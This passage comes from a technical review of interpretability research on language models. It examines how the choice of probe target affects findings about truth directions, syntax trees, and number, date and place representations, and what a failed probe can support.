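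### Editing along truth directions

Marks and Tegmark carried out an early test of whether models use these directions. They gave LLaMA-2 models prompts that labelled two Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE and ended with an unlabelled third. They then added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of that third statement, or subtracted it. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did genuine true ones, or the reverse. These are the scores for directions found by subtracting averages:

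| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

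Directions from logistic regression were much less effective in the smaller model (0.13 and 0.19 for cities), although they classified the translations about equally well.

Adding negations to the training data improved the edits in all four comparisons. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, this changed the direction from g + h to g, so the model's answer probably depends more on g. Marks and Tegmark were surprised that adding "smaller than" statements made the edits worse in the 13-billion-parameter model. A likely reason is that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements have opposite truth directions in that model, so combining them would cancel most of the vector and weaken the edit. In the larger model, where the directions agree, the scores hardly changed.

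In the last row of the table, a direction that separated likely from unlikely text, with no reference to truth, turned "false" into "true" almost as well as some of the truth directions did. Truth and probability are strongly correlated for these translations, so the experiment can't fully separate them. The translations were also all affirmative, so τ and τp were identical. To separate g from h, one could add each to the model's activations on affirmative and negated statements. If the model uses g, adding g should make both kinds of statement look more true. If it uses h, adding h should make affirmative statements look more true and negated ones more false.

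Ying and colleagues compared general directions with domain-specific ones, but did not split their test by polarity. They edited one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers on 1,024 factual questions. On average, the domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a change of 0.05 alters the ratio by only about 5%. The general direction also came partly from data on lying to please a user, which has little to do with factual questions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of specific directions, useful for detecting falsehoods but not part of how the model produces answers.

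Lampinen and colleagues found that the same edit could push the model's answers in opposite directions at different points in a conversation. We would expect this if a context variable reverses the truth direction. But they made these edits before the answer and trained their probes on activations at the answer, so the edit and probe results may not involve the same representation.

### More context variables, or no single truth?

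One response to the remaining failures is to keep looking for context variables. Polarity explained the failures on negated statements, and opposite day worked the same way. If this approach is right, researchers should be able to trace each new failure to a variable they can identify from the text. Probes should transfer within each value of that variable, and training on a balanced mixture of values should recover a direction that also works on topics left out of training. Probes should also do better on entirely new tasks as their training data become more varied.

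The alternative is that "truth" is the researchers' name for several variables that usually agree, such as what is accurate, what the model would answer, and what it would say in its current role. Azizian and colleagues hold a similar view, concluding that models have several "geometries of truth" that depend on the task. This view predicts that training on more tasks will help with those tasks and close relatives, but that probes will keep failing on unfamiliar ones. It also predicts that the variables will diverge when someone sets them against each other, as happened in the chakra conversation.

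That conversation is hard for the first view to explain because no single switch accounts for it. The probe reversed on questions about chakras but not on questions about science, so the context variable would need a separate value for each question. Any relabelling would succeed with that much freedom, whereas the one in Othello used a single bit per board. A defender could avoid this problem by changing the target to "what the current role would say", which a reader can judge from the conversation without looking at the activations. If a linear probe for that variable worked in every conversation, it would explain the reversals, but it would no longer be a probe for truth.

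## Did probes for sentence structure depend on the target in the same way?

The choice of target affected what probes for sentence structure could find, but it did not overturn an earlier conclusion. Researchers already had evidence that language models represent some syntax, the way words combine into phrases and sentences. They did not know whether the models represent the structure of a whole sentence. To test this, they needed a way to compare a syntax tree with a set of vectors.

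### Trees as distances

A *dependency parse tree* links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" depends on "was", "went" on "chef", "to" on "went" and "store" on "to". The *tree distance* between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Chef" and "was" are 1 link apart, while "store" and "was" are 4 links apart even though they are next to each other in the sentence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post, uses this example to explain why a language model might benefit from the tree. The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", although the chef was the one who had run out.

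The distances determine the tree, apart from the direction of its links, because linked words are the ones at distance 1. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, therefore looked for trees in the distances between activations. Their *structural probe* multiplies each word's activation h by a matrix B and predicts

d(i, j) ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

which is the squared straight-line distance between words i and j after the multiplication. Training adjusts B to minimise the average error over all pairs of words in sentences with annotated trees, and the same B has to work for every sentence. To turn the predictions into a tree, the researchers connect all the words using the smallest possible total distance (the minimum spanning tree).

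They measured the percentage of links this tree got right and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances:

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| ELMo, random layer added | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
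| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The random layer is untrained but still mixes in information from the surrounding words, so it is the hardest baseline to beat. The best BERT layer beat it by 22.7 points. Giving B more than 64 or 128 rows did not improve the results further, so the tree seems to occupy a small part of an activation with 768 or 1,024 numbers.

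These scores also depend on how B is trained. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) trained the same parameters with a parser's objective. This method got 11.1 percentage points more of the links right in English than the structural probe, but the structural probe did better on distance correlation.

### Why the distance has to be squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances consistently worked better than plain ones. They gave no scores for the plain version and left the reason as an open question.

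Plain distances cannot match the parse tree when a word has three dependents. In the tree, each dependent is 1 from the central word and 2 from the other dependents, so with plain distances the central word has to lie exactly halfway between any two dependents. If it is at the origin and the first dependent is at v, the second and third must both be at −v, which makes the distance between them 0 instead of 2. Adding dimensions does not help. Squared distances can match the tree if the dependents are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each is then 1 from the origin, and the squared distance between any two is 1 + 1 = 2.

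Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, proved that any tree can be laid out so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. They put the root at the origin, gave each link its own direction perpendicular to all the others, and placed each word one unit along its link's direction from the word it depends on. A path of m links is then m perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between its ends is m. Unsquared distances work only for trees that form a single chain, and for any power below 2, some trees cannot fit.

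The directions do not have to be exactly perpendicular. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and would typically put the squared distances off by about 4%. BERT's trees deviate much more from an exact embedding, in which every link would have a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues found average squared lengths from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

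Squaring the prediction has the same effect as changing the target. A probe that predicts plain distances would fit these trees if its target were √d instead of d. Replacing d with √d adds no information, as in Wattenberg's gravity example.

But the contrast is probably much weaker than in Othello. Three dependents spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the central word are 1.73 apart, not far from the 2 that a plain-distance probe needs. Taking the square root preserves the order of the distances, so both versions produce the same tree for a given B, but the choice changes which B the training finds.

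### Is the structural probe linear?

In the original structural probe, only the multiplication by B is linear, although *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes the method as "a learned, linear distance function" and *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) calls such probes "linear probes". The output is a quadratic function of the activations, so it can compute XOR. For example, if one coordinate of each word's activation is +1 for singular and −1 for plural, the squared difference between two words is 0 when they agree in number and 4 when they don't.

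A weighted sum cannot give tree distances either. Suppose a probe scores two words as w·hᵢ + u·hⱼ + b. The distance from a word to itself is zero, so the score must reduce to w·(hᵢ − hⱼ). Swapping the two words changes the sign of this score but not the distance between them, so the score would have to be zero for every pair. A strictly linear probe for tree distance would therefore fail on every network, and its failure would be no evidence about syntax.

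Researchers who allow some nonlinear probes need a reason to exclude others. Lee and Kondor, whose polynomial probes came up earlier, derive a limit from the fact that an activation's coordinates are partly arbitrary. They prove that, under standard assumptions, two models with identical outputs can differ in their final activations only by an invertible linear map and a shift. Such a change of coordinates should therefore turn any probe in a family into another probe in the same family. They also require every probe in the family to be a weighted sum of functions from one finite list, which prevents the family from fitting arbitrary data. Only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both conditions.

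Squared distances meet the criterion because they are second-degree polynomials. Plain distances also remain distances after a change of coordinates, but they fail the criterion because they are not polynomials and no finite list of functions can produce them all. The criterion also excludes the probes with a ReLU hidden layer that researchers used on Othello-GPT.

This is a good reason to prefer a squared distance to an arbitrary nonlinear probe, but it has two weaknesses. The proof about coordinates covers only the final layer, while structural probes work best in the middle layers, where Lee and Kondor accept that other symmetries may apply. A low-degree probe can also still do part of the computation itself. On their agreement task, an XOR-type target, the large gain over linear probes came from a multiplication that the probe performed. A probe with every second-degree term gained less,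 probably because it overfitted the training data.

The structural probe's nonlinear step is fixed in advance, since it only squares the coordinates of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) and adds them up. Its success therefore supports the claim that some linear map of the activations positions the words of a sentence so that the squared distances between them roughly match their distances in the parse tree. It doesn't show that the distances themselves are linearly encoded.

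### Was there a negative claim to overturn?

Earlier probing results on syntax were mostly positive. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) had reported strong representations of syntactic phenomena, and Hewitt and Manning mention a 2018 study that extracted phrase-structure trees with a more complicated probe. They cite no earlier claim that language models lack syntax or encode it nonlinearly, and say only that "open questions remain" about whether the models encode entire parse trees. They contributed a simpler and more specific account of how a network might encode a tree.

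The resemblance to the Othello case is limited. In both cases, a probe worked better after researchers changed the form of the variable, but nobody had published the weaker result for plain distances as evidence about what language models represent.

### Adding the type and direction of each link

Distances alone cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, which gives the direction of a link. Neither probe identifies the type of link, such as subject or object.

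Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, looked for both the type of relation and which word depends on the other in the direction of B(hᵢ − hⱼ). They trained the matrix B of their *polar probe* to make the squared lengths of these vectors match tree distances, as before. They also trained it so that the vectors for linked words would point the same way when the relation is the same and be perpendicular when it differs. To classify a new link, they find the relation whose average vector lies closest to the same line as the link's vector. Whether the two vectors point in the same or opposite directions then shows which word depends on the other.

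This part of the target, the direction of a link, suits a linear readout. A weighted sum that is zero between a word and itself has to change sign when two words swap places. That rules out distances, which are the same in either order, but the direction of a link requires this change of sign.

The polar probe distinguished relation types with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for a polar probe trained on a random network. The raw activations scored 0.80 and the structural probe scored 0.74, so a map trained to fit distances apparently made relation types harder to read than in the raw activations. The structural probe's low score is not surprising, because it was trained without relation labels, but anyone who looked for relation types only in its output would have underestimated how well the language model represents them.

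At layer 16, the polar probe got the words, direction and type all correct for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. It was no better than the structural probe at finding which words are linked.

The two aims conflict whenever a relation occurs twice. In "big red ball", both adjectives depend on "ball" in the same way. If that relation always had the same unit vector, the adjectives would be at the same point, and the squared distance between them would be 0 instead of 2. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) mentions that the structural probe may have succeeded because differences between words encode their relations. This can be only part of the explanation, since something else has to keep the two adjectives apart.

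Unlike √d, the new target contains information that the old one lacked, because the distances don't determine the relation types. The polar probe therefore tests a richer description of the sentence. Diego-Simón and colleagues did not edit activations, so they did not test whether language models use these directions.

### Parsing a sentence before it ends

BERT processes a whole sentence at once, but GPT-2 computes each word's activation before it receives the next word. "Even though the band left the party" might continue with "I stayed", which makes the party what the band left, or with "went on", which makes the party the subject of a new clause. No probe of GPT-2's activation at "party" could therefore always recover the finished tree.

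Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues nevertheless found in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) that the structural probe worked almost as well on GPT-2. The largest version matched BERT-base, with a distance correlation of 0.85. In their example, the probe first links "party" to "left". When the model reads "went", the activation for "went" is closer to that of "party" than the activation for "left" is, so the minimum spanning tree changes even though the earlier activations stay the same.

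Distances still cannot represent a link that is waiting for a later word, or give probabilities to two possible readings. Eisape and colleagues therefore changed the target from the finished tree to the state of a parser partway through the sentence. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees, and at each step it can link the top two in either direction or move on to the next word. In "the dog bit the vet", it reads "the" and "dog" and makes "the" depend on "dog". It then reads "bit" and makes "dog" depend on "bit".

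They trained three kinds of probe to predict these actions. The first used the distances and depths from structural probes. The second fed the activations for the top two partial trees into a network with hidden layers. The third had no explicit stack and used all the earlier words. The second kind built the most accurate trees, though the third was better at predicting individual actions.

The team then edited GPT-2's activations to make one reading more probable according to a probe, using a gradient method like the one Li and colleagues had used on Othello-GPT. Only edits made with the second kind of probe changed the predicted continuations as expected. In the best case, at layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, continuations that fit the "went on" reading became about eight times as likely. The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, but 3 nats would be about twenty times, and eight times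 is 3 bits. Eisape and colleagues call the effects "small in absolute terms".

These edits are better evidence than the structural and polar probes provide that GPT-2 uses the information the probe reads, but they do not show that GPT-2 keeps a stack. As with the colour-probe edits on Othello-GPT, the gradient may have changed a simpler feature that the probe was combining with others, such as whether "left" has an object.

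Hanna and Mueller (2024) object in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* that the probe assumes a mechanism the model is unlikely to have. They used sparse autoencoders, which do not require a target, to find features that affect how the small model Pythia-70M continues ambiguous sentences. Some features detected the subjects of clauses or the ends of subordinate clauses, while others just detected particular words, such as "the". Different features favoured different readings of the same sentence, so the model seems to keep both readings open. But this account is incomplete too, because the selected features reproduced the model's preferences poorly, scoring 0.20 for one type of ambiguity and 3.48 for another, where 1 would be a perfect match.

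### Do the probes detect syntax or something correlated with it?

A probe might link "dog" to "barked" because of what the words mean, without any information about sentence structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences modelled on Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They trained probes on ordinary sentences, then replaced many words in the test sentences with invented ones of the same grammatical form. The syntax trees stayed the same, so a probe that detected only syntax should have done as well on the altered sentences as on the originals.

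All the probes did worse. For probes trained with a parser's objective, the percentage of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but BERT still beat a baseline without context by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, BERT's lead in distance correlation over a baseline that ignored the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

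Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes may be at fault. The models may also process invented words badly, since such words were rare or absent in their training data. Also training the probes on sentences with invented words would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not have enough invented words.

They also argue that a tree without directions or relation types is too easy a target. Five words can form only 125 such trees, compared with just over a billion when the trees include direction and 36 relation types. The polar probe partly meets this objection, because guessing is much less likely to produce a correct labelled tree. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) addresses a related complaint, that a single overall score can hide the hard cases, by scoring the structural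 probe separately on each of 42 relations.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) reports that both structural and polar probes favour links between nearby words, a bias that has little to do with meaning. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". For very deep links in ordinary sentences, the probes were about as accurate as the raw activations. The predictability of the words made little difference, but this does not contradict the Jabberwocky results, because a word's predictability is not the same as its meaning.

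The researchers suggest that the training data may have biased the probes, because most of its links join neighbouring words. They also suggest that the language models may not represent the harder structures accurately, or may encode them in a curved form that a linear map distorts. The choice of target could also have contributed to the failures. The error with "cabinet" was somewhat less common in BERT, and a left-to-right model computes its activation for "keys" before it reaches the verb. A probe for the partial parse that reads only the activation at "are" could test whether the model has identified the right subject by then.

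## Do numbers and other entity properties look nonlinear only under some targets?

Numbers are the closest parallel to the Othello case. Early probes recovered their values only roughly, and researchers inferred that language models store numbers imprecisely. Later probes recovered the values almost exactly because they were trained to predict digits or repeating waves instead of overall size. The choice of target also affects how linear the encodings of days, dates and places look, but in those cases changing it has mostly not overturned earlier conclusions.

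### High correlation, low precision

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. They trained linear probes to predict log₂ of each number. The predictions correlated closely with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half came within 1% of the right number.

They suggested that the models might use a stronger, nonlinear encoding, or that the encoding might be imprecise. They concluded that the encoding was linear or nearly linear, because probes with a hidden layer did no better. This made imprecision the more natural explanation.

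A probe can have a high correlation and still score low on precision. The logarithms in this dataset run from about 3 to 33, and an error of 1% in the number is 0.014 on that scale. If its errors are normally distributed, a probe that explains 99.99% of the variance will put only about 13% of its predictions within 1% of the true number.

One of the team's own experiments hinted at a different encoding. They asked Mistral for 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activation at the digit 7 with one from a run where that digit was 9. The answer changed from 6912 to 6932, as if only the tens digit of 5678 had changed.

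### Waves and digits

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) disputed the inference that language models' representations of numbers are "highly imprecise". They studied input embeddings, the stored vectors a transformer starts from, in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 series, which have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. Earlier work had found wave-like patterns in such embeddings, where some combinations of coordinates rise and fall at regular intervals as the number increases.

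The team therefore built a probe that gives each integer n a score and picks the highest:

score(n) = (W₂s(n))ᵀ(W₁x)

Here x is the embedding, s(n) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of n at different frequencies, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. Because s(n) is defined for every integer, the probe can recognize numbers that were not in its training data. An ordinary classifier could not, because it needs separate weights for each number. Each model has only one embedding for 42, so a classifier that never saw that embedding would have no way to learn the weights for 42.

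The wave probe was nearly perfect on held-out numbers for almost every model. It beat probes for a number's value, logarithm and binary digits. When the team shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, the wave probe's accuracy fell to zero, so its accuracy did not come from the sines and cosines alone.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little regularity. It still gets 99.95% of simple additions right, so the probe's failure can hardly mean that the model doesn't encode the numbers.

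Input embeddings are easier to probe than the later activations that Zhu and colleagues studied. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the test to every layer of six models, with the numbers in ordinary sentences. Wave probes identified held-out numbers with over 90% accuracy in most settings, and most of the poor results came from the first and last layers.

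*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by a multiple of 10 or 100. A model that represented only a number's approximate size would more often be off by one or two.

A separate probe for each digit mapped the activation to one of ten positions on a circle. For numbers up to 2,000, these probes got every digit right 91% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 92% on Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes that placed the whole value on one circle with 2,000 positions were right less than 1% of the time.

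The digit probes needed less precision, because neighbouring digits are 36° apart on their circle and neighbouring values are only 0.18° apart on the large one. But this doesn't explain why base 10 worked so well. Probes for the same numbers' digits in other bases typically scored no more than 20%, although base 9 or 11 requires about the same precision as base 10.

### Ten digits on a circle

A small example shows how a digit can look nonlinear under one target and linear under another. Suppose a network represents the digit t by two coordinates:

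x = cos(2πt/10), y = sin(2πt/10)

The best linear fit to the digit itself is 4.5 − x − 3.08y, which gives these predictions:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The fit explains 63% of the variance. After rounding, eight of the ten predictions are wrong, and the other two, for 4 and 5, lie exactly halfway between two digits. Any weighted sum of x and y follows a single smooth wave around the circle, whereas the digits rise steadily from 0 to 9 and then drop back to 0.

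If the target is the pair (cos, sin), a linear probe is exact, because it only has to copy the two coordinates. A linear classifier with one score for each digit k also works:

cos(2πk/10)x + sin(2πk/10)y = cos(2π(t − k)/10)

This score is highest when k = t. A linear probe can therefore read the digit as a category or as a position on the circle, but not as a quantity. Unlike the ownership labels in Othello, the new labels add no information, because the digit and the pair determine each other.

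One circle could hold every number from 0 to 999, but a little noise would make neighbouring numbers indistinguishable. Several circles work like the hands of a clock, where a slow one gives the rough size and faster ones give the exact number.

### Did the target change, or the probe?

Levy and Geva changed both the target, from a number's value to its digits, and the probe, from linear to circular. Linear probes for the digits showed similar trends but were less accurate, so the switch to digits probably mattered more than the switch to a circular probe. The probe that used one large circle for the whole value failed, which also suggests this.

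Kadlčík and colleagues also changed both the target and the probe, replacing one quantity with 1,000 categories and forcing the probe's weights to follow waves. Each category's score is still a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, so the probe is still linear. The result contradicts only the idea that a single direction holds a number's exact value, though the paper presents it as contradicting the broader finding that models encode numbers linearly.

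The plain value probe failed to generalize to new numbers, and the waves made that generalization possible. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 coordinates for each of the 1,000 embeddings, so unless the embeddings are unusually redundant, some set of weights recovers all 1,000 values exactly. But another set would recover the values just as exactly after a random shuffle.

This is a real reversal on precision, at least for integers below 1,000. It is milder than the Othello reversal because Zhu and colleagues had raised imprecision only as a possibility, and they worked with much larger numbers. The conclusion on linearity did not change, since they had already concluded that the encoding was linear.

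There is some evidence that models use these encodings. Levy and Geva rotated one digit of a number halfway around its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. Llama 3 8B then gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Editing the value along a single direction gave the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit circles affect the model's output, but the model probably represents the number in other ways too.

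Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the Llama 3 1B embeddings of four numbers that their probe had misread, so that the embeddings fit the wave pattern. The error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

A comparison can also be easier to decode linearly than the values being compared. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Linear probes estimated the logarithm of each number, but comparing the two estimates was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. A linear probe trained to predict which number was larger was 94% to 99% accurate overall, and in four of the models it did much better on close pairs than comparing the estimates did. The models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

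This is a parallel, not a reversal. The comparison probe also read a later token, and the model could have done the comparison itself by then.

### Days, months and the sum in between

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to look for multidimensional features. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, a linear fit to the day's number would explain only 66% of its variance, whichever day counts as zero.

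The team then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They fitted a linear probe to the circle's two coordinates and moved the activation for one day to the position of another. They also replaced the rest of the activation with its average, so that no other encoding of the original day could affect the answer. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

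Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the team copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from months to addition produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

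The same study has a close parallel to Othello. The answer starts to emerge at layer 18, but probes for the resulting month's position on its circle do not work reliably until layers 22 to 25. Probes trained on ordinary addition, with waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, already find circles at layer 18. A researcher who looked only for a twelve-month circle might conclude that the model had not yet worked out the answer.

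The sum contains more information than the month, because a sum of 14 determines the month as February, but February could come from a sum of 2, 14 or 26. The circular probes also searched only the five strongest directions of variation, which may be partly why they failed. Nobody had used these probes to claim that the model lacked the answer, so this case too is only a parallel.

### Is a circle one feature or two?

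Researchers disagree about whether these circles count against the linear representation hypothesis. Some argue that they don't, because a circle can be described by two coordinates, and a weighted sum can recover each one. Anthropic's distinction between linear and one-dimensional features allows a two-dimensional feature like this to count as linear.

Engels and colleagues argue that the circle is a single feature that cannot be split. They call a feature reducible if some rotation separates it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The coordinates of a circle meet neither condition, however the axes are rotated. They are not independent, for example, because y must be 0 when x is 1.

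They have since described their features as linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. Both sides therefore expect a linear probe for the two coordinates to succeed, but they disagree about what to call a feature. That disagreement matters more for editing than for probing, because changing x alone usually moves the point off the circle.

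It is also unclear whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours, as if position on the circle also depended on the time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size.

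When they moved a day halfway to its neighbour, the model's prediction of the hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large edit along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. They then edited an early layer in small steps around the circle, and the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If so, the variable is better described as one of seven days than as an angle, although a linear classifier can read the day either way.

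### Raw or logarithmic?

When a quantity varies widely in size, a probe could target either its raw value or its logarithm. If a network stores log x along one direction, a linear probe for log x is exact, but one for x explains only about 75% of the variance for numbers spread evenly between 1 and 1,000. For numbers between 500 and 600, a linear probe for x explains more than 99.9%, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight. Testing only a narrow range of numbers can therefore hide the difference between the two targets.

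AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, compared the gaps between successive powers of ten in six models. On a raw scale, each gap is 10 times the previous one, and on a logarithmic scale, the gaps are equal. The ratio between successive gaps was 0.54 to 1.33 along the strongest direction of variation, so the spacing was roughly logarithmic.

The team also used a method that searches for directions related to a target, in this case the raw numbers. The ratios then ranged from 1.15 to about 15. The layers differed too, but the raw labels probably led the method to a less compressed direction. Random strings of letters also produced compressed spacing, so some of the compression may reflect the length of the input.

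*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, compared with 14% to 32% for differences between the numbers themselves. The logarithmic scale also fit better than the raw scale for durations and physical distances.

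Cacioli's result agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues, whose probes predicted log₂ x throughout. Cacioli presents it as resolving a conflict, on the reading that Zhu and colleagues found a raw scale. But "linearly" in their title refers to how the probe reads the number, not to how the numbers are spaced.

The scale that fits best may not be the one the model uses. Cacioli edited activations along a direction for logarithmic size while the model compared two quantities. These edits had about four times the effect of random edits in early layers, but only 1.2 times the effect in later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest.

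In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared several possible shapes. Durations fitted a logarithmic line best, though the team warns that its examples were logarithmically spaced. Calendar dates mostly fitted a circle when the question was who did something first, but formed clusters when the question was about the season. The best target may therefore depend on how the model has to use the information.

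### Places and historical dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) got good results with linear probes even though the targets were raw coordinates and dates. On Llama-2-70b, the probes explained 91% of the variance in latitude and longitude for places around the world and 84% of the variance in the years historical figures died. Adding a hidden layer raised these scores by at most two percentage points. Garg found that probes for the world coordinates scored well above what the surface form of the input could explain.

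Latitude and longitude may not be quite the model's own coordinates, though. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of training, the probe tended to place it in the right direction relative to other countries but in the wrong absolute position. When they limited the probe to the strongest directions of variation, it ranked places correctly well before it could predict their coordinates. They infer that the probe must learn to convert the model's coordinates into human ones.

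A sphere might match the model's representation of places better than latitude and longitude do. Tiblias and colleagues found that a sphere fitted cities better than the alternatives they tried in three small models. If a model stored places as points spread evenly over a sphere, a linear probe would explain 99% of the variance in latitude but only 56% in longitude, because longitude jumps from 180° east to 180° west in the Pacific. Few of the places people write about are near that line, so the loss on real data should be much smaller. A spherical target might improve the fit, but the linear probe's result was already positive.

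A poor linear fit does not always mean that the target needs a new scale. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports that linear methods explained at least 79% of the variance in five of six entity properties in Llama 2 13B, but only 43% for elevation. Elevation also showed the least orderly progression from low to high. A logarithmic target would compress the wide range of elevations, but it would not fix this disorder, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the values. The model may not know how high many of these places are.

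## What can a failed probe support?

A poor result like the one for elevation can have several causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two explanations for low probe accuracy: the information is absent, or the probe is not expressive enough. A third is that the probe was aimed at the wrong variable, as happened with the colour probes on Othello-GPT. All three can produce the same score, so a failed probe can only make some of them more probable.

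### How much should a failure change the odds?

Let H be the claim that a network encodes some state linearly under some natural variable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a researcher gives H a probability of 0.8 before probing. If H is false, a linear probe fails with probability 0.95. If H is true, it still fails with probability 0.3, mostly because the researcher may have picked the wrong target. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H after a failure is

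(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.43 ≈ 0.56

So H is still more likely than not. If the researcher knows that the target is right, the chance of failure under H drops to 0.05, and the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.23, or about 0.17. The conclusion depends heavily on how much the researcher trusts the target.

If the probe always fails on a wrong target and fails 5% of the time on the right one, the figure of 0.3 implies a 26% chance of choosing a wrong target. After the failure, there is a 49% chance that the state is linear and the target was wrong, a 44% chance that H is false, and a 7% chance that the probe failed on the right target. A wrong target is the most probable explanation, even though the researcher had about a three in four chance of choosing the right one.

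If a probe for a second target also fails, and its chance of failing under H is again 0.3, the probability of H falls to about 0.29. This assumes the two failures are independent, which they often aren't. On Othello-GPT, for example, probes for whether a disc is black and whether it is white would fail together.

### Where could the numbers come from?

The prior should depend on the variable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives one general reason to expect linear encodings: networks repeatedly rescale their activations, and a feature stored as a direction survives this better. Merullo and colleagues, cited in the survey by Lee and colleagues, found linear relations between pairs that often occur together in training text, such as countries and capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. A prior of 0.8 might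 be reasonable for countries and capitals but much too high for companies and chief executives.

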